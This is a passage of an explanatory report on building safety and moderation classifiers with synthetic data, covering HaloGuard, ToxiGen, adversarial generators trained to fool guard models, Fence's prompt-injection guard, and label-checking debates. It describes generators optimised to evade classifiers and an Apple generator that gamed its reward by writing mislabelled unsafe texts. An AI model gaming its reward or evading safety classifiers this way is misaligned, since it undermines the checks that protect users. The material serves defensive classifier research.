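| English | 22.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% |

The original problem seems largely gone for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the rate is almost the same as for English. The gap looks bigger in the report's text because it compares these rates with 4.3%, an English figure from other benchmarks. The Indic and Southeast Asian rates are still very high, but each may describe a single language. Weighting the groups by how many of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark, belong to each reproduces the report's overall average of 23.9%, and that benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

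The developers attribute this to these two groups having the smallest shares of harmful training records, 28.7% for Indic and 30.1% for Southeast Asian languages. But their own breakdown shows a smaller share (25.4%) for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the classifier did much better. A shortage of harmful examples should also cause missed violations rather than false alarms. The cause is still unclear, so a developer who translates both violating and allowed examples should test the classifier separately in each language.

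### How well does HaloGuard perform?

Astroware AI fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, on the data. Training took 8 hours on two H100 processors for the smaller model and 31 hours for the larger, which has 4 billion parameters. The developers compared both models with other guard models on seven English benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows F1 as a percentage for three of the benchmarks and the average over all seven.

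| Model | Parameters | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard4 | 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 72.1 | 70.8 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 68.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 74.1 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8B | 83.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard | 4B | 87.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

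These are strong results for such small models, but on Aegis, another of the seven, Qwen3Guard-Gen outscored the larger HaloGuard, 91.4 to 88.0.

The developers ran these tests themselves and took some of their seeds from the training splits of ToxicChat, WildGuard and two versions of Aegis. They did not use the test splits, but their synthetic texts may still resemble the test prompts in style and subject. Some competing models presumably had a similar advantage, such as WildGuard on its own benchmark.

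The other three benchmarks don't appear in the list of seed sources. The smaller HaloGuard averages 94.1 on them and PolyGuard-Qwen averages 90.9, so HaloGuard's lead doesn't come entirely from benchmarks on that list. But nearly all of its lead on these three comes from OpenAI Moderation, because most models score close to 100 on the other two.

The false-positive rate of the larger model is uncertain. The abstract gives 3.5%, while a summary table gives 4.7%. The miss rates also differ, at 9.6% where the false-positive rate is 3.5%, and 7.7% where it is 4.7%. The smaller model has rates of 4.3% and 9.5%, so by one account the extra size reduced false alarms and by the other it reduced misses. If 1% of prompts were violating, precision would be about 21% with the first pair of rates and 17% with the second. The choice makes little practical difference, since most flags would be wrong either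 way. (The developers also reviewed the benchmarks' labels and blame many of the apparent misses on them.)

The HaloGuard report has no ablation that removes the matched pairs or replaces them with the same number of ordinary harmless texts. HaloGuard's good scores could therefore come from the pairs, the realistic seeds, the more than one million training records or a good base model. A fair comparison would keep dataset size and label balance fixed, and measure both consistency on new matched pairs and false positives on real traffic. XSTest, a benchmark designed to detect needless refusals, would not be an independent test because about 21,000 of the seeds came from it.

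### How many boundary cases should a training set contain?

Almost three-quarters of HaloGuard's harmless records are boundary cases. Dobrovolskyi (May 2026) used far fewer in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*. This classifier sorts documents into seven categories, such as medical records, leaked passwords and safe documents. Of its 78,358 training examples, 6,134 (7.8%) are in a group called "hard negatives".

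That name has a broader meaning than the term does here. GPT-4 originally wrote 6,400 examples for this group. In 3,000 of them, a dangerous document appeared to be safe. Another 2,500 were the reverse, and the other 900 were mixed or partly redacted. If the final set kept the same proportions, safe documents that looked dangerous made up only about 3% of the training data.

Even so, the classifier wrongly flagged only 2% of 250 safe test documents. Four commercial models, given a prompt instead of training, wrongly flagged between 22% and 63%. But the test documents were synthetic and came from the same developer as the training data. The classifier was also built on a 27-billion-parameter model, which may need fewer examples than a small one to distinguish a real password from a placeholder in a tutorial.

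HaloGuard's developers say they adjusted the mix to control false positives, but neither project published results for other shares. Each share is therefore its developer's choice and shouldn't be treated as a recommended value.

Kaushik and colleagues' older experiment is a better comparison because it used the same 1,700 revised reviews with different numbers of originals. Accuracy is again in per cent.

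| Originals | Revisions | Share of revisions | Word weights, originals | Word weights, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 1,700 | 50% | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 | 1,700 | 8% | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| 19,000 | 0 | 0% | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

Diluting the revisions from half of the data to 8% lowered the word-weighing classifier's accuracy on revised reviews by 11 points. BERT's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on revised reviews, or about six of the 488 in the test set, and rose by 4.7 points on original ones. A pretrained language model seems to need a reasonable number of matched pairs, but not a data set made up mostly of them. These reviews expressed clear opinions about films, however, and finer distinctions in a moderation policy may require more examples.

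A large share of boundary examples also risks more labeling errors, because texts near the line are the easiest to mislabel. Sharma and colleagues advise developers who generate attacks automatically to check that the harmless queries aren't so close to the boundary that they add noise, although they had not tested all of their advice in controlled experiments. If 3% of HaloGuard's harmless-boundary records were violations, about 18,000 examples would teach the classifier to allow what the policy forbids. A developer could start with a modest number of carefully checked pairs and add more only while results on real traffic and on new pairs keep improving.

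## How are generators optimised to produce harder and more realistic examples?

The systems described so far give a generator instructions and examples, sometimes including a classifier's past failures, but do not change the generator itself. A developer can also change how the generator chooses words, its weights, or its standing prompt. Each change requires feedback on the generator's texts. This feedback can be the classifier's errors, a judge's opinion on whether a text looks real, or the text's position in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. All the systems below use the resulting texts to fine-tune a classifier, not to revise a prompt.

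### Steering the choice of words

In *ToxiGen*, an early system of this kind, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 as it generated text. They produced 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 benign for each group. They balanced each group separately because web data often mentions a minority mostly in abusive text. In one earlier dataset, over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could learn to flag any mention of them.

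GPT-3 first received a list of toxic or benign sentences about a group and wrote another one like them. For a harder subset, the researchers added feedback from HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. They used beam search, which keeps the best few unfinished sentences (ten in this case) and tries to extend each of them. The score for each possible next word was

0.5 × log *p*(language model) + 0.5 × log *p*(classifier)

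The first probability measures how natural the next word is. The second is the probability the classifier assigns to the label the researchers wanted it to give by mistake, which is "benign" if the prompt contained toxic sentences and "toxic" if it contained benign ones.

Suppose the prompt is toxic and GPT-3 gives one continuation a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. HateBERT gives the first a 0.2 chance of being benign and the second 0.9. Because the weights are equal, the search ranks continuations by the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.08 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The second therefore ranks slightly higher, although it is the less natural continuation.

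Only 14,174 of the statements, about 5%, came from this steering. To test it, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated one steered and one ordinary statement for each of 125 prompts. The steered statements fooled HateBERT 26.4% of the time and the ordinary ones 16.8%, a difference of 12 statements. But steering can also get a "benign" label by making the statement benign. When the prompt was toxic, annotators judged only 40.3% of the steered statements toxic, compared with 67.7% of the ordinary ones.

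This matters because the researchers used the prompt's label as the training label, so a harmless statement generated from a toxic prompt was labelled toxic. They then fine-tuned two classifiers on ordinary text, on an equal amount of steered text, and on both together. The table gives the ROC AUC for each. For human-written texts, the score is an average over three existing data sets.

| Classifier | Test texts | No extra data | Ordinary | Steered | Both |
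|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | Human-written | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| HateBERT | ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa | Human-written | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The synthetic data clearly helped on human-written texts, though much less than on ToxiGen's own texts. Steering made little difference on the human-written texts: the steered text did slightly better with one classifier and slightly worse with the other. The combined set did best, but it was also twice as large.

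### Rewarding the generator for the classifier's mistakes

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained the generator itself to find the classifier's weak points, whereas steering does not change its weights. Their generator takes a labelled seed and writes eight new versions in a chosen language, each meant to keep the seed's label. The versions that the classifier misjudges join its training data. They also help train the generator through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to write the preferred one. Here the preferred text is one that the classifier misjudged.

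Deng and colleagues describe this as a game. The generator tries to raise the classifier's loss, the classifier tries to lower it, and a penalty of strength β keeps the generator close to its original version. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the generator's best response is

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × (1/*p*)^(1/β)

A text for which *p* is 0.1 gains nine times as much as one for which *p* is 0.9 when β = 1, and 81 times as much when β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore produces harder texts that are less like those the generator wrote before optimisation.

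They prove that, for a suitable β, the two players converge on an equilibrium where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that both players can adopt any probability distribution, which real networks can't do, and that every rewrite keeps its seed's label. The second assumption is more worrying, because keeping only the classifier's apparent mistakes concentrates the labelling errors.

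Suppose the generator writes 1,000 texts and gives each one its seed's label, but 50 have changed in a way that makes that label wrong. The classifier classifies 90% of the texts in each group correctly. It therefore misclassifies 95 of the 950 correctly labelled texts. It also classifies 45 of the 50 mislabelled texts correctly, but these look like mistakes because its output disagrees with the seed's label. When the 140 apparent mistakes are added to the training data, 45 of them (32%) have the wrong label, compared with 5% of all the generated texts.

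The finished 0.5-billion-parameter classifier was nevertheless good for its size. Its average F1 on six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model. It's hard to tell how much of this came from difficult examples. The biggest gains after the first round were in Spanish and German, which made up only about 10% of the seed data but nearly 60% of the first round's synthetic data, so more text in those languages would probably have helped even if the examples had been easy.

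### What happened at Apple

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar two-stage loop at Apple, using a classifier with only 300 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter generator without the usual safety restrictions.

In the first stage, they calculated the classifier's loss on every training example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss, which were likely to be errors or oddities. From the rest, they kept the examples with above-average loss, calling them "hard but learnable", and fine-tuned the generator on those. They then used the generator to produce 10,000 new examples and trained the classifier on them.

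The second stage used reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the generator's reward. The method, GRPO, compares each text's reward with the average of its batch and makes above-average texts more likely. The generator again wrote 10,000 examples for the classifier.

The researchers mainly wanted to improve results on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real messages to a chatbot. The table gives F1 and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

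| Examples added to the classifier's training | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| From the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator lowered F1 by 11 points but raised AUPR by almost 5. The classifier had probably become better at ranking messages, while its scores had shifted so that the old threshold no longer suited them. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. A shift in scores doesn't explain the results of the second round of reinforcement learning, which left both F1 and AUPR lower than with no generated examples.

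The fine-tuned generator's examples gave better results on other datasets, raising F1 from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard and from 0.595 to 0.615 on OpenAI Moderation. But the researchers published results for reinforcement learning only on ToxicChat, where it never helped. Their conclusion that adversarial training improves small classifiers therefore rests mainly on the fine-tuned generator's results.

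When they read the generated texts, they found that the generator had learned to write unsafe messages when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. The loss function gives a higher reward for an easy text with the wrong label than for a hard text with the right one. A real boundary case might get an unsafe score of 0.5, for a reward of −log 0.5, or 0.69. A plain violation labelled "safe" might get an unsafe score of 0.99, for a reward of −log 0.01, or 4.6, which is more than six times as high.

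The generator also broke down when trained with reinforcement-learning methods that constrained it less, soon producing long rows of stars, scattered punctuation or the same comment over and over. Ilin and colleagues also found that the classifier needed at least three passes through its data before the loop began. Otherwise, the generator produced trivial texts that fooled the classifier, which then overfitted to them.

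### Difficulty and realism pull in different directions

A classifier can have a high loss on a text because the text lies near the policy's boundary, because it is unlike anything a user would write, or because its label is wrong. The developer wants only the boundary cases, but high loss alone doesn't identify them. Stronger optimisation for high loss increasingly favours strange or mislabelled texts, which are easier to generate than subtle ones.

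Apple's first stage guarded against this crudely by discarding the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which the researchers treated as probable errors. The second stage had no such limit, and it gave the largest rewards for the kind of text that the first stage had discarded.

One remedy is to reward the generator for a classifier error only if the text is also good. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a Chinese guard model. The generator rewrote each training prompt four times, and the untuned generator rated the rewrites for quality from 1 to 5. The most preferred texts were those that the classifier misjudged and that scored at least 3. *CHILLGuard* tried ordinary DPO and an adaptive version, which relaxes the penalty for moving away from the original generator on batches where the generator doesn't yet clearly favour the preferred texts. The table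 shows F1 for three sizes of classifier.

| Source of additional examples | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Untuned generator | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| Generator tuned with DPO | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Generator tuned with adaptive DPO | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Examples from the untuned generator produced most of the 8-billion-parameter classifier's improvement over training with no additional examples, and ordinary DPO added 4.4 points. For the smallest classifier, DPO made the examples less useful than those from the untuned generator. They may have been too hard for that classifier to learn from, although the adaptive version of DPO helped it by more than five points. The test set came from the same pipeline as the training data, with similar rewriting, so these gains may be smaller on ordinary messages.

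### Using position in an embedding space

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measures how closely their directions agree. Developers can use this measure to keep synthetic texts close to real ones, to make them differ more from each other, or to move them away from texts with the other label. These aims can conflict, and the systems below pursue different ones.

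Ilin and colleagues generated a million examples by augmenting and paraphrasing existing ones, then kept only those with a similarity of at least 0.60 to real ToxicChat examples. Training on the filtered set gave an F1 of 0.77 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.55 for the unfiltered million. The gain from filtering was much larger than any from their adversarial loop. Training on 100,000 examples had given 0.59, so increasing the quantity alone did little to help.

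The filter suits a developer who has some real traffic and wants synthetic data to match it. But it discards texts unlike anything in the sample, which may include new kinds of violation. The result comes from a benchmark that also supplied the filter's real examples, so a classifier for other traffic might gain less.

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), developed at the bank Capital One, used position in the space while generating examples. It started with 600 examples of each of four kinds of harmful text and added to them in two steps.

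For the first step, they added up the embeddings of all the tokens in an example and called the sum its target vector. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to rebuild a text from its target vector and its label. The training loss was

cross-entropy + 3 × weighted distance between the target vector and the output's tokens

The weights favour the tokens nearest to the target, so one close token does much to satisfy the second term. When the researchers used the average of all the tokens instead, the model wrote very short texts. The sum doesn't preserve word order, so the model can't copy the original exactly and writes a variation instead. This step added 600 texts per category that were close to the originals in the embedding space.

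In the second step, another language model rewrote these texts more freely. An embedding model checked that each rewrite differed enough from its source, and a language model checked that it kept the same label and followed at least one of the rewriting instructions. If a rewrite failed a check, the checking model explained the problem and prompted another attempt. This step added 1,200 texts per category.

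The table gives macro F1 on two benchmarks. The last column is for a training set the same size as the previous column's, but with a random sample of second-step rewrites that had not gone through the checks.

| Classifier and benchmark | Original | With first step | With both steps | Both steps, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
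| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The evidence is strongest for the checks, because those two columns use the same amount of data. The gain ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, and in one case the unchecked rewrites left the classifier worse than it was after the first step. The benefit of the embedding target is less certain, because the first step doubled the amount of data and the researchers didn't compare it with adding 600 ordinary paraphrases or 600 more real examples.

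The experiment also seems to have tested whether classifiers can tell types of harm apart, such as violence and insults, whereas most moderation work tests whether they can tell violating texts from allowed ones. In nearly every row of the published results, the overall F1 equals the average for the four harm categories, which suggests there was no "harmless" label. If so, the results don't measure false positives on allowed texts. Rad and colleagues report that the improvements over the original data are statistically significant, but they resampled the test set without repeating the training, so this doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

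### Moving away from neutral text

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) used embeddings for the opposite purpose, to push toxic texts away from allowed ones. Because safety-trained language models can refuse to write toxic text, it used a language model only to write neutral text and small neural networks, one for each type of toxicity, to write the toxic text.

ToxiGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator improves by trying to fool a discriminator, a second network that judges its output. The discriminator here sorts texts into the types of toxicity, neutral and fake. Training alternates between two steps:

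- In the toxicity step, the generator lowers its text's cosine similarity to the nearest text in a pool of neutral ones.
- In the authenticity step, it raises the discriminator's belief that the text is a real example of its type.

The researchers alternated the steps because the toxicity and authenticity losses differ in size and change at different rates, so one could dominate a single weighted sum. If toxicity dominated, the texts would become extreme and unnatural, while too much weight on authenticity would leave them close to neutral.

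They tested the method on four hate-speech data sets, replacing half of the training data with synthetic text. The table gives macro F1, averaged over the data sets and five runs.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real data | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Plus duplicated toxic texts | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Plus back-translated texts | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Plus texts by Mistral, shown five real examples | 54.8 | 56.5 |
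| Plus ToxiGAN without the toxicity step | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Plus ToxiGAN | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Plus the missing real toxic texts | 54.8 | 57.6 |

ToxiGAN had the best average score of the synthetic methods, but it beat much simpler ones by less than one point. With BERT, back-translation, which only translates real texts into German and back, achieved more than half of ToxiGAN's gain. There was also little room for improvement, since restoring the missing real texts raised the score by only 1.6 points with BERT and 2.4 with RoBERTa.

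The toxicity step accounts for about 0.8 points. It probably doesn't work by supplying boundary cases, because it moves violating texts away from neutral ones and so makes the violations more obvious. In three of the four data sets, the classifier also had to distinguish between types of toxicity, which a GAN with a separate generator for each type may capture well. Li and colleagues therefore mainly tested a way to correct label imbalance when a language model refuses to write violations.

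### A judge that looks for synthetic text

A GAN's discriminator returns a number, which gives the generator little information about what to change. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) replaced the discriminator with a language model that gives reasons. They worked at JPMorgan Chase on guard models for two internal applications. One was a search engine for financial reports, which needed protection from prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions). The other was a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product and should not respond to unrelated queries.

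Fence doesn't change any of the generator's weights. It improves the generator's prompt in a loop:

1. The generator receives some real, harmless queries and a description of what the guard model should block. It writes new violating queries or alters the harmless ones until they violate the rule.
2. The judge sees one real and one synthetic query, decides which is which, and explains its choice.
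3. A model summarises the explanations into features that gave the synthetic queries away and features that made them look real.
4. An optimiser rewrites the generator's prompt to reduce the first group of features and increase the second.

If the judge often identifies synthetic queries because they are complete, polite sentences, the next prompt might specify fragments and typing mistakes. The loop stops when the optimiser predicts little further improvement or reaches a set number of rounds.

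The judge is instructed to assess only a query's language and ignore whether it suits the application. Otherwise it could identify every synthetic query by detecting the violation, and the optimiser would respond by making the queries less violating. In the extreme case, the generator could pass the judge's test every time by copying harmless queries, which would all enter the training data labelled as violations. The loop itself has no step that checks whether a query really breaks the rule, so optimising for realism alone can produce wrong labels, as optimising for difficulty did at Apple.

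Lakara and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on 500 real harmless queries and 500 synthetic prompt injections. For off-topic queries, they used 250 real harmless queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. The test sets contained only real queries that people had labelled. The prompt-injection set had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, and the off-topic set had 154 safe and 46 unsafe.

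| Classifier | Off-topic, macro F1 | Off-topic, accuracy | Injection, macro F1 | Injection, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, untuned | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-1B, one-pass synthetic data | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-1B, data from the full loop | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The untuned model may never have flagged anything, because its figures for both off-topic queries and prompt injection match those of a classifier that always answers "safe". Its accuracy on off-topic queries is the highest of any model, at 0.77, but always answering "safe" would also get 154 of 200 right, which is 0.77. That would give an F1 of 0.87 for safe queries and zero for unsafe ones, for a macro F1 of 0.44. On prompt injection, always answering "safe" would get 467 of 581 right, which equals the untuned model's accuracy of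 0.80.

The off-topic counts here are rough estimates from accuracy and macro F1. The model trained on data from the full loop caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 safe ones. The model trained on one-pass data caught only about two off-topic queries. The loop improved prompt-injection results less, adding about 17 correct answers out of 581.

By the same reconstruction, GPT-5.2 also caught only about two of the off-topic queries. A model this strong could surely recognise more of them with a good description of the topic. The researchers had another language model write its prompt to avoid favouring either side, so the comparison isn't good evidence that fine-tuning a small model beats carefully revising a prompt for a large one.

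### When "synthetic" comes to mean "unsafe"

In Fence's training data, every unsafe query is synthetic and every safe one is real, so a classifier could learn to detect synthetic text instead of violations. The validation set has the same design, so it wouldn't expose the problem. This shortcut may be easy to learn. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a study on detecting machine-written text, found that such texts form a compact cluster in an embedding space, while human texts are more spread out.

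The same problem appeared when the researchers tried to improve the judge's prompt along with the generator's. After one round, the judge's prompt described real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful, and instructed the judge to look for harmful content instead of synthetic language. This happened because harmfulness predicts which query is synthetic. The researchers froze the judge's prompt to prevent this, but harmfulness and synthetic origin are still perfectly correlated in the classifier's training data.

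Fence's test sets contain only real queries, so they give some evidence of whether the classifier took the shortcut of detecting synthetic text. A perfect detector of synthetic text would label every test query safe and score 0.44 on off-topic queries. The model trained on one-pass data scored 0.45, so it may have learned little else. The model trained on the full loop's data scored 0.66, so it must have learned something about the topic. The loop may have helped mainly by removing clues that made synthetic text easy to detect. On prompt injection, even one-pass data gave 0.86, perhaps because attempts to override instructions have recognisable wording whether a person or a model writes them.

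A partial shortcut could still lower recall, because real violations would look too human to flag. It could also cause false positives that these tests would miss. If a customer used a chatbot to polish a harmless question, the classifier might treat the polished wording as a sign of a violation. The classifier could learn such a shortcut even from examples that fool the judge, since fine-tuning can pick up differences that a prompted model overlooks.

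*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a moderation system for images, video and text with a similar split. A model writes violating variants of real allowed content, such as descriptions with exaggerated promises, so all the positives are synthetic and all the negatives are real. But the classifier that applies the policy reads model-written summaries instead of the original content, so its text for allowed content is machine-written too, which may make the shortcut less useful.

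A more direct solution is to have the generator write examples of both labels in the same style. HaloGuard's matched pairs do this, and *HaloGuard 1.0* also describes using a model to rewrite some of the records to sound more human. Fence could do something similar by generating harmless queries with the same optimised prompt style and mixing them with the real ones. A developer can also test the classifier on such queries. If it flags harmless synthetic queries much more often than harmless real ones, it has learned to detect the generator.

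## Who decides the correct label of a boundary case?

A boundary case is useful because a small change would reverse its label, but this also makes it easy to mislabel. The generator can write an allowed text when the developer asked for a violation, or the other way round. A closer reading of the text can correct this kind of error. The policy may also be unclear about the case, so that careful people who know the rule still disagree. Whoever owns the policy then has to decide the label.

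### Missed targets and open questions

Mazza and Levi give an example of generated text that didn't match the requested label. Their rule barred a company's chatbot from revealing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. They asked for an allowed dialogue in which any coordinates belonged to landmarks or general locations, but the generator wrote a reply that listed three named technicians with their exact coordinates. Without a check, this clear violation would have entered the training data labeled as allowed.

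*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples uses its default definition of unsafe instead of the developer's policy, and often writes something harmless. Training on these harmless texts as unsafe examples leads to needless refusals.

The correct label is sometimes an open question. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes, "Most people your age manage on the lower dose." This is arguably both a recommendation to a particular user and general information, and a second or third reader can't settle the label until the pharmacy decides what it wants.

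People disagree much more about texts near the boundary. Two annotators who labelled Bluesky posts for Majumdar and colleagues agreed on every post in a set of safe ones, but disagreed on 120 posts in a set that came close to being moderated and 163 in a set that Bluesky had moderated. Most of these disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats. Crowd workers labelling texts for *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier for Singapore, had detailed instructions with examples, but they all gave the same safe-or-unsafe label only 52.9% of the time.

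*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts labeling disagreements by cause. Some are operational failures. For example, an annotator who should judge only a chatbot's reply might mark a safe reply as unsafe because the user's question was unsafe. Others come from an ambiguous policy, such as one that doesn't cover a reply that declines to answer but shows the user where to look. The rest reflect different values, for example about whether factual information on sex is acceptable.

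Wrong labels do the most damage when they are consistent. As in the forum example, when a classifier can't tell texts apart, their scores settle at the share labelled violating. Suppose the pharmacy's training data include 100 replies that quote a leaflet, all of which are allowed. If 20 are mislabelled by chance, the scores settle near 0.2 and the classifier still passes such replies. If the labeller believes that quoting any dose is advice and mislabels 80, the scores settle near 0.8 and the classifier flags them all. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) treats it as established that pretrained classifiers tolerate moderate label noise, and that class-dependent noise hurts more than uniform noise.

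### Trusting the request, asking people and asking again

The simplest approach is to keep whatever label the developer requested. This can work when the label depends on a fact the developer controls. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes classifiers for Portuguese legal communications whose training labels come from code that first sets the facts, such as whether a court granted an injunction, and then produces a text that states them. To catch ambiguous wording, the developers train a classifier on the training templates and check that it recognises the type of legal act in all the remaining templates. They rewrite any template that reads as a different act. This would be hard to do for a policy about tone or intent, because no single fact in a specification makes a remark demeaning.

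Human raters can judge tone and intent. Google's developers had three people rate each example for *ShieldGemma* and took the majority label. A majority vote protects against one careless rater, but it doesn't resolve cases where qualified raters disagree. If 60% of qualified raters would call a text violating, the majority of three raters picked at random will call it allowed about 35% of the time, so the label depends largely on which raters are picked.

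Models can replace human raters for clear cases. In *LionGuard*, when the human raters were unanimous and the models were too, human and model labels matched more than 90% of the time in every category. But this figure excludes contested texts, where a developer most needs to know whether a model's label is right.

A developer can also find doubtful labels cheaply by having one model label each text several times. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) had a model classify each text three times with some randomness, then measured how many answers matched the most common one. Texts whose answers varied may be edge cases, and their labels are less likely to be correct. However, a model that misapplies the policy in the same way all three times gets a perfect consistency score.

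### How BARRED checks a label

In Mazza and Levi's method, BARRED, several copies of a model argue about each label. The method needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples. A language model first splits the task into dimensions, or features that affect the label. For the rule about repeated questions described below, these could include how similar the messages are and where they occur in the conversation.

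The model then lists possible values for each dimension and estimates the probability of each value. Asking for a whole distribution makes the model less likely to return only the most typical values. Mazza and Levi tested how much these lists matter by training on data from different numbers of values, with five random selections for each number. As the number of values increased, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

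To write an example, the system draws a dimension, one of its values and a label, each with equal probability, so the requested labels come out about even. The generator has to write a boundary case that fits all three and explain why the label is right. The example then goes through a debate:

1. An advocate argues for the requested label and never changes its position.
2. Two judges each choose a label and give reasons. One has instructions to be lenient and catch as many positives as possible, and the other has instructions to be strict.
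3. If they don't both choose the requested label, they read the other agents' arguments and vote a second time.
4. If they still don't both choose it, the generator receives the objections and rewrites the example, keeping the same dimension, value and label.

The rewritten example goes through a new debate. The system discards an example that still fails after a set number of attempts. Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 accepted examples per task and used GPT-5-mini for every role.

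The debate easily corrected the dialogue about the technicians, which had missed its target. Both judges called it a violation in both rounds. In the new version, the chatbot refuses to locate individual staff and gives the coordinates of two service centres.

Using two judges can also catch errors that one of them misses. Another task was to decide whether a research plan followed its instructions. One plan labelled as valid used Wikipedia's programming interface, which wasn't on the list of available tools. One judge accepted the plan at first and the other objected, but both rejected it in the second round. The rewritten plan used only the listed tools.

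### Three questions about a bet

Under the rule about repeated questions, the chatbot must respond with a specific redirect message if a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. One example was supposed to be a dialogue without enough repetition to trigger the rule, and the system drew "the use of opposites" as the value for it. Swapping a word for its antonym changes the meaning, so the new message shouldn't count as a repeat.

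The generator wrote an example in which a customer asks about a parlay, a bet that combines several smaller bets called legs. The customer asks whether adding legs increases the potential payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, then whether removing legs decreases it.

In the first round, the first judge said the dialogue didn't have enough repetition and the second said it did. In the second round they swapped positions, apparently because each had convinced the other. The argument that it had enough repetition was that all three questions are about how the number of legs affects the payout, even though one is phrased as the opposite of another.

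The policy's wording makes this harder to settle. The rule applies when a user repeats a message "3 times", but the description of the requested label allows up to three repetitions. It's also unclear whether the original message counts. If it doesn't, three similar questions contain only two repeats, so the dialogue might not trigger the rule even if all three questions mean the same thing.

The generator removed the second question and added an unrelated one about cashing out early. The new dialogue has at most two similar questions, so its label is correct under any of these readings. But a classifier can no longer learn from the dialogue whether opposite questions count as repeats, which was the point of the example.

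### Results on tests labelled by people

Mazza and Levi fine-tuned several small models on the accepted examples and compared them with models that only received the policy in a prompt. The table shows accuracy on human-curated tests, with the number of test items in brackets.

| Classifier | Repetition (158) | Privacy (112) | Plans (164) | Health advice (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
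| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prompted | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on synthetic examples raised its accuracy over prompting alone by 44 points on repetition and 41 on plans, so the examples taught it something that helped it match people's labels.

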